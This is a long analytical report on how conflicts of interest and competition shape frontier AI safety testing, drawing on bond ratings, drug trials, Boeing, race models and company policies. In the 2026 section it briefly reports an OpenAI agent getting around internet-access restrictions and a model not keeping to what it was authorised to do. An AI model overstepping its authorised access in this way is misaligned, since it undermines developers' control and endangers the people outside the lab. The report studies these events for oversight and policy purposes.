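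Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. They found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and that the difference disappeared after S&P switched to charging issuers. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change.

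S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. The ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as would be expected if S&P had a commercial motive.

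A more innocent explanation is that a company that pays an agency may also show it confidential information, which may give the agency good reason to be more optimistic. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) supports this explanation with evidence from the same episode. After each switch, the agency that charged issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, and it gave its more optimistic ratings to companies that later earned higher profits. Both explanations could be true, since a closer relationship could have given the agencies both better information and a reason to please issuers. Private information may also be most useful for rating riskier bonds, so the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could fit either explanation.

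Evidence from later decades is harder to explain innocently. Research summarised in the Review of Finance, an academic journal, found that the most optimistic ratings went to whichever class of bonds was earning the agencies the most. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (securities built from bundles of loans) as from corporate bonds, and by 2009 this had reversed. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of two teams inside a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of debt bundles judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Separating assessors from sales may therefore help even within one company.

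Having investors pay for ratings, instead of the companies being rated, doesn't fully remove bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which people who rated companies for paying investors leaned towards the position their client held. They leaned less when the rated company had sophisticated investors of its own who could scrutinise the rating. Similarly, an evaluator who relied on money from campaigners for strict AI rules might overstate the risks.

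### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug trials have stronger defences against bias than bond ratings. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is taking which drug, so nobody can easily bias an individual result. Manufacturers still pay for most trials of their own products, and researchers have compared those trials with others for decades.

Lundh and colleagues pooled 75 comparisons of industry-sponsored and other studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The comparisons cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of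 the independent studies favoured a product, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show a difference either way.

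Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding. A reviewer who checked each study for technical faults would have passed many of them and still ended up with a skewed view of the drugs.

Manufacturers can reply that they pay to test drugs they already expect to work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that they do, and that they also choose weaker drugs for comparison. To remove both effects, Oostrom compared trials that tested exactly the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor came out ahead of Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three that others funded.

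Across all the drugs, a product looked 49 per cent more effective when its own manufacturer was involved in the trial. Most of this gap arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. Doses, trial lengths and patients differed little between funders. The gap also narrowed after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require pre-registration, in which researchers announce a trial before they run it. Other things changed in those years too, and Oostrom studied only antidepressants and antipsychotics. But her design deals with the manufacturers' best reply, and her results show that properly conducted tests can mislead the public if a company chooses which of them people see.

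### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The closest parallel to an AI developer's own safety staff comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees, known as authorised representatives, check on the agency's behalf that a design meets its rules. At Boeing, they helped certify the 737 MAX airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people and leading to a worldwide grounding, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

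The House Transportation Committee (2020) documented several instances in which these employees failed to alert the FAA to possible problems with safety or certification. In 2016, for example, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them, Business Jet Traveler reports. Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. The committee concedes that no rule required Boeing to share the result.

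A regulator can depend on a company without taking a salary from it. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). In a survey, FAA employees said they thought their managers cared more about helping the industry reach its goals.

This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. The committee's majority staff drew the conclusions, and they listed conflicts of interest among the authorised representatives as only one of five main causes (Fortune, 2020). The others included mistaken assumptions about pilots and pressure to update the aircraft quickly and cheaply. The FAA answered that its certification processes "have consistently produced safe aircraft designs" (quoted in AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*).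 That is a reasonable point, because many safe aircraft have come through the same system and nobody knows whether government engineers would have caught the fault in MCAS. The case shows a plausible way for such arrangements to fail, in which an employee notices a danger and tells the company but the warning never reaches anyone outside, though it can't show how often they fail.

### How honest assessors drift

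Auditors in Gujarat must often have known that they were inventing readings, but raters and medical researchers may have believed their own conclusions. Psychologists have studied how people in their position can come to sincerely hold a biased view.

Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe the basic effect, self-serving bias, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). They and their colleagues had pairs of people act out the two sides of a lawsuit over a road accident. Both sides read the same file and then guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for guessing well. Those who played the injured person guessed about $14,500 more than those who played the defendant. In another version, some participants learned their side only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6 per cent failed to settle, compared with 28 per cent of the pairs who had known from the start. Much of the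 bias therefore seems to enter while people are taking in the evidence, before they consciously weigh it. Warning participants about the bias didn't help, but asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did.

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman apply similar ideas to accountants in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They argue that auditors come round to a client's view gradually, through many small judgements that each seem reasonable. They call this moral seduction. An auditor who let a doubtful figure pass last year will find it awkward to object to a slightly worse one this year. The paper doesn't test this theory. Bazerman and other colleagues had earlier made the stronger suggestion that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The Gujarat results count somewhat against this, because auditors there became more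 truthful once the incentives changed. But the lottery also loosened their ties to particular plants, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of money from those of a long relationship.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets people make allowances for it, but it can also make the advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked participants to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with help from an adviser who had studied it up close. Advisers who were paid more when the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if this arrangement was undisclosed and about $24 if it was disclosed. Participants who knew about the arrangement discounted the advice, but by too little, and their estimates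 were less accurate than those of participants who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected a discount, or because they felt that disclosure had relieved them of responsibility.

Giving advice about a jar of coins is very different from writing a safety report, and the people advised in this experiment could neither check the advice nor find another adviser. Disclosure worked better in later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, where advisers who could decline a conflict of interest often did so when they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Frontier developers don't have that option, because they can't easily stop profiting from their own models.

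### How far the comparison with AI holds

The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutant at the same outlet, with the same methods, and compared their readings with a fixed legal limit. Dangerous capabilities are harder to measure, because a score also reflects the testers' effort. If an outside team gets a lower score than the developer, it may have tried less hard. A higher score is more informative, since a model that has carried out an attack is evidently able to. Repeat testing of AI can therefore expose a developer that has underestimated a danger, but it can't confirm that a model is safe.

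Repeat testing doesn't help when a rule is disputed, as with the one about misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A bond rating is also a matter of judgement, but bonds eventually default or pay out, so researchers can check years later whether the raters were too generous. The disasters that capability thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened, and if they never do, that won't prove that the companies assessed the risks well. There are also too few frontier developers and releases to produce statistics like those Lundh's team drew from thousands of trials. For these reasons, the figures from other industries can't show that AI companies understate risks by 27 per cent, or that independent payment would remove 80 per cent of the errors.

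AI also changes faster than a factory or an aircraft. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They add that audits thorough enough to rule out serious deception by the company are not yet feasible. Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and would gain from more demand for audits, so these admissions run against their interest.

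Even accurate reports might change companies' behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. Plants there reduced their pollution because the regulator did cut off plants' electricity, and only the plants most at risk of losing it reduced their pollution much. A developer whose report shows a serious danger is constrained mostly by its own policy, which it can revise.

Of the findings that carry over to AI developers, the direction of the bias is the most secure, because it recurs in both waste water sampling and antidepressant trials, and because psychological experiments produce it in people with very little at stake. If anything, the developers' staff are more dependent than the Gujarat auditors, who worked for separate businesses and had other clients. Developers could object that they would suffer from an accident themselves, whereas a textile plant's pollution mostly harms its neighbours.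 But Boeing also had strong reasons to avoid a crash, and its employees' warnings went no further than the company. OpenAI's staff also let early warnings pass before the Hugging Face breach.

The 2014 study of bond ratings also supports part of the companies' case. It suggests that assessors can get better information when they are close to those they assess, which is the best argument for having developers run their own tests. Griffin and Tang's finding suggests that a company could keep that advantage and reduce the bias by giving the final judgement to staff whose work doesn't depend on the launch.

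Oostrom's results may be the easiest to apply, because selective publication doesn't depend on how hard something is to measure. A developer could announce before testing which tests it will run, how many times, and what result would count as crossing a threshold. This wouldn't improve the tests, and staff would sometimes need to depart from the plan when a model behaved unexpectedly. But readers of the system card could see which results were missing. They would learn more from that than from a statement that the company has a financial interest in its own model, which they already know.

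## How competition affects testing time and release decisions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release to run more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

It is much less clear how strongly this affects what companies do. Economists have modeled when rivals would cut corners, and journalists have collected accounts from people who test AI systems, but nobody appears to have checked the economists' models against companies' actual decisions.

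### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

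A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. The second team's AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also the most that team can expect to gain from winning. If it accepts second place, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e). It is indifferent between winning and losing when

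s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e.

The leader sets its safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any safer, the second team would do better by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it an expected value of 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and its expected value would be higher than the 0.35 it would get by losing. Raising the enmity to 1 cuts the leader's safety to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

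A close race is therefore more dangerous than a one-sided one, and extra teams usually add to the danger because they tend to narrow the lead. Knowing how capable each team is can also add to the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind may cut safety to stay ahead. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random from between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is about 33 per cent, and if each knows both, it is about 42 per cent.

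The model leaves out much of what companies deal with, including the risk of losing customers or being sued. It also has a single finishing line, whereas frontier developers release new AI systems every few months and can change course between releases.

### When caution pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks why drug companies, which also gain from moving quickly, don't race to the bottom on safety. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper argues that safety failures are expensive in established industries because customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators impose penalties or block sales.

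Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so they can't pay more for a safer one. Developers may not know either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on precautions. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country if they dislike the rules. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but this works poorly when an accident could be catastrophic.

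Askell and colleagues also question whether being first is worth much. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer rules, and in some industries these benefits outweigh a head start. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which a head start has at least moderate value and companies care only about profit. When OpenAI published the paper, it acknowledged in a summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), that competitive pressure could cause AI companies to under-invest in safety.

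*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the timing of a release more directly. Two companies each decide whether to launch now or spend another period testing. A launch shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and a company that launches first gets a larger share of the market. If the head start is valuable enough, both may launch too early. But they may also launch too late, because each would like the other to take the risk of finding out. As the likely danger of the technology rises, the companies go from launching too early to waiting too long. When the danger is high enough, neither would launch early even if they had agreed on a joint plan.

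This model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not for an AI model whose files anyone can download and keep.

Choi and colleagues also show that a company can launch at the wrong time even without competitors. Its interests match society's only if the harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it pays for, equals its customers' benefit divided by its profit. For example, if a company pays for a tenth of the damage it causes, it leaves $9 of harm unpaid for every $1 it pays, so its customers would have to gain $9 for every $1 of its profit. If they gain less, the company has an incentive to launch too early.

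Competition can even improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several businesses that buy access to the same language model, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer embarrassing mistakes has lower costs and can take business from the others, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The company that supplies the language model may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of its improvements. Tsoy considers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. The result fits Askell and colleagues' argument, since customers quickly notice a rude or unreliable chatbot but can't observe a small chance of disaster.

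### Models in which companies react to one another

The recent models mostly agree that competition can increase danger, but they disagree about whether fear of a disaster would stop the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that share a fixed pool of resources and must each choose between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. With more companies in the model, a larger share of the pool goes to speed. Once the market is large enough, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that this happens because a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

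*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model in which companies keep racing if the advantage of being first is large enough, no matter how terrible the shared disaster would be.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting companies watch one another. In its model, two companies advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 2 per cent. If the month carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out the industry, the company will continue. If the chance is 3 per cent, it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. When each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the danger gets much worse, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they find out only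 after a delay, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. But they studied knowledge of a rival's capability, which a leader can use to judge how much safety work it can do without losing its lead. In *Racing to Ruin*, the useful knowledge is whether the rival has stopped. Companies could share that they have stopped without revealing everything about their capabilities.

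A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers companies that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, either can be stable, and the outcome depends largely on what each company expects of the other. Holding back becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal models for a time, because one could build up a lead before the other noticed. This concern is realistic, since the Hugging Face breach involved a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

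Gan (2026) estimates in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that three competing companies would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering for AI research to building AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the computing power each devotes to research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 per cent.

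These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and sets the strength of the rivalry at the level that would make them do so. Impatience and the harm that companies impose on one another explain less than a tenth of the pressure needed to produce that speed, so rivalry has to explain the rest. If real companies hurry for some other reason, such as scientific ambition or pressure from investors, the model's estimate of rivalry would wrongly include it.

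Gan also finds that when one company slows down to the pace that would suit the whole industry, its rivals slow only part of the way, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. They find that a company can persuade its rivals to slow down too by making a believable commitment to caution, although a company that can rewrite its own policy may struggle to make one.

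### An experiment on falling behind

Experiments can show whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

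Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they expected a higher maximum risk to make players more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. They then looked for other patterns in the choices of the 338 participants they analysed. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, a result that held in several versions of the analysis. Falling behind, which gives the paper its title, had a weaker effect that was only just statistically significant in one version and not significant in another.

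The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them, whereas a developer's mistake can harm outsiders. The reaction to an opponent's last move is still relevant because companies have written a similar reaction into their safety policies.

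### Promises that depend on what rivals do

An adjustment clause in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says this last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety".

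OpenAI reasons that a dangerous capability does most of its harm once anyone can get it. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will prevent fewer attacks while still inconveniencing honest customers. This argument is sensible when the two models are equally capable and easy to obtain. It is weaker if OpenAI's model is better or has far more users. OpenAI would also itself judge whether the rival's product was comparable.

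The clause allows OpenAI to lower its standards in response to the least careful developer. OpenAI has to stay more cautious than that developer, so the clause can't start a race to the bottom. These conditions come from the 2025 version, which OpenAI has since said it will revise.

Anthropic made a larger change to its safety policy, which originally committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the required safeguards were ready. Gallagher reports that the company dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, and OpenAI must then explain its response, whereas Anthropic's new policy may allow it to continue because a competitor is close, even if that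 competitor has done nothing careless.

Anthropic's new position closely resembles the leader's strategy in the race model, where the amount of safety depends on the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues described that strategy to explain how a race could end in disaster even if every team behaved rationally, not to recommend it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". In Gan's model, one company's pause would reduce the danger only a little, which partly supports him. Anthropic could add that if it stopped, less careful companies would lead the field. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare models harmless gives another reason to drop a promise that nobody could realistically keep.

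The change has still made Anthropic's future commitments harder to believe, which matters if believable commitments persuade rivals to slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns, so even a company founded on safety would have to behave like one that maximised profit.

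Outside reviewers who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Competition is an obvious explanation, but the four companies may also have realized that they made these promises before they understood the technology.

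### The record on testing time

The first well-documented rush came in early 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in February Microsoft and Google announced competing chatbots within a day of each other. In April, *The New York Times* reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Google from launching its chatbot because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ethics specialists at Microsoft had raised similar concerns the year before. Both companies went ahead, though they limited access at first and described the products as experiments or previews.

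In 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the newspaper the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its latest models, compared with months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That month, METR published its assessment of OpenAI's o3 model. It said it had done the work in a relatively short time with simple tools, and expected that more effort would have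 drawn better performance from the model.

None of these models is current, and the companies have since rewritten their policies, so the reports are poor evidence of how OpenAI, Google or Microsoft test today. But the complaint has continued. In July 2026, some outside testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, which reduced the number of runs they could do each day.

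The speed of the industry helps explain why long tests now put a company at a competitive disadvantage. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses Epoch AI's archive of test scores to estimate how often the leading developers improve on their own results. The typical time between improvements ranges from about 2.6 to 4.8 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic are the fastest. A company that tested a finished model for six months, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, could expect each of its main rivals to improve once or twice before the model launched.

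Rivalry also affects what companies work on. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources away from other planned products. This is good evidence that OpenAI reacts quickly to a competitor, but it doesn't show that it shortened any safety tests.

Longer tests before launch wouldn't prevent accidents like the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said afterwards that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm.

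### Restraint in 2026

The clearest examples of restraint so far came after that breach. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it paused for two weeks in August the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and that it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations before ordinary subscribers, and it limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

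Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent again got around restrictions on internet access. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Meta also delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

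These decisions don't fit easily with the simplest version of the race model, in which a company with a close rival keeps cutting its precautions. OpenAI stopped work while Anthropic and Google were still competing with it, but it did so after an accident, when carrying on might have led to lawsuits, new laws or another embarrassing breach. Askell and colleagues would expect a company to benefit from caution in those circumstances. The pauses also show only that OpenAI will accept a delay of weeks when the danger is obvious, which is much easier than accepting a delay of many months for a danger that nobody has yet seen.

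Some company leaders have wanted to go further if their rivals do the same. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered "I think so", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed. But Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

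In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. He also promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

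That criticism deserves to be taken seriously, because a common limit on speed would make it harder for newcomers to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI. But the companies' support could also be sincere. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. In his model, a company gains from such rules even if it cares only about profit, so its support is weak evidence of its motives.

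The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commits companies to safety controls and audits. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and in November Gan still described it as the industry's latest response. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop their models. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. In practice, audits might slow companies somewhat if they had to finish one before each launch. OpenAI's own requirements already slow its releases, but the company can loosen them without anyone else's approval.

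### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to delay new products. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and such an agreement could look like a cartel restricting supply. A safety purpose might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned engineers from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress.

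An agreement on minimum safety tests would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on dates or computing power. Askell and colleagues note that companies can stop competing over how little they spend on safety while still competing in research. Each company may still slow down on its own, as OpenAI did, and companies may jointly ask the government to impose a limit. A limit set by law would bind companies that hadn't agreed to it, and Gan's model suggests this would work best.

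Antitrust law can also protect the public from agreements to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. An agreement between AI companies to "coordinate on safety" could similarly become an agreement not to outspend each other on it. An antitrust exemption for AI would need to let companies agree to withhold dangerous models while still prohibiting agreements to delay better safeguards.

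### Separating competition from other causes

The best evidence that rivals influence safety decisions comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI listed a competitor's behaviour in its framework as a reason to change its safeguards, and Kaplan said Anthropic had dropped its promise because of competition. Both companies had some interest in blaming their rivals, which sounds better than admitting that safety was expensive. But OpenAI published its clause before it had any particular decision to excuse, so the clause is hard to dismiss as a pretext.

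The evidence on testing time is more ambiguous. Automated tests can take less time without being less thorough, and a model that closely resembles its predecessor may need fewer new tests. The testers who spoke to Axios also complained about the cost of computing. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks testers get short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. A company with no competitors could treat testers the same way.

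A monopolist would also want to impress investors, as OpenAI does before its reported share sale. A policy that limited every company's speed would therefore relieve the pressure from rivals but not reduce a company's own desire for revenue.

Researchers could learn more by comparing how long the same company tested similar models when a rival was about to launch and when none was, but they lack the dates for most models. System cards describe the tests but usually omit each test's start and end dates and whether the company had already chosen a launch date.

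## Boards and committees that can stop a release

A company can slow down without waiting for its rivals if someone inside has the authority to refuse a launch and is willing to use it. OpenAI has given that authority to a committee of its nonprofit's directors. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rely mostly on their own executives, although outsiders choose some of Anthropic's directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

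OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members that OpenAI announced were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release.

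Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as testifying in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a launch to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said the company hadn't pushed back. He was testifying in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that any such committee has delayed a frontier model. But OpenAI hasn't said which models were involved or for how long, and short delays to minor products would mean much less than a long delay to a flagship.

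The committee's powers are now part of an agreement with two states. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, so OpenAI made commitments to keep them from doing so. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board. The company's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues.

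The most useful commitment lets the committee halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. If staff interpret an ambiguous threshold in the company's favour, as critics say they did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the committee can still stop the release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. California's attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

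The company must also lend the nonprofit the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. Within a year, a second director besides Kolter had to serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. Delaware obtained similar terms, including advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

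Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, but its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. By September 2026 the group was more critical. It found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee oversee the company. OpenAI hadn't yet named the second independent director, due by late October. In July it had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

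The memorandum requires most of OpenAI's directors to be independent, but it lets the board decide whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgement. OpenAI can therefore classify a customer's chief executive as independent, much as it can interpret its own capability thresholds.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could put OpenAI's models into its own products, so a safety check at OpenAI alone would not have covered those products. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, with representatives from both, to review the most capable models before either company deployed them.

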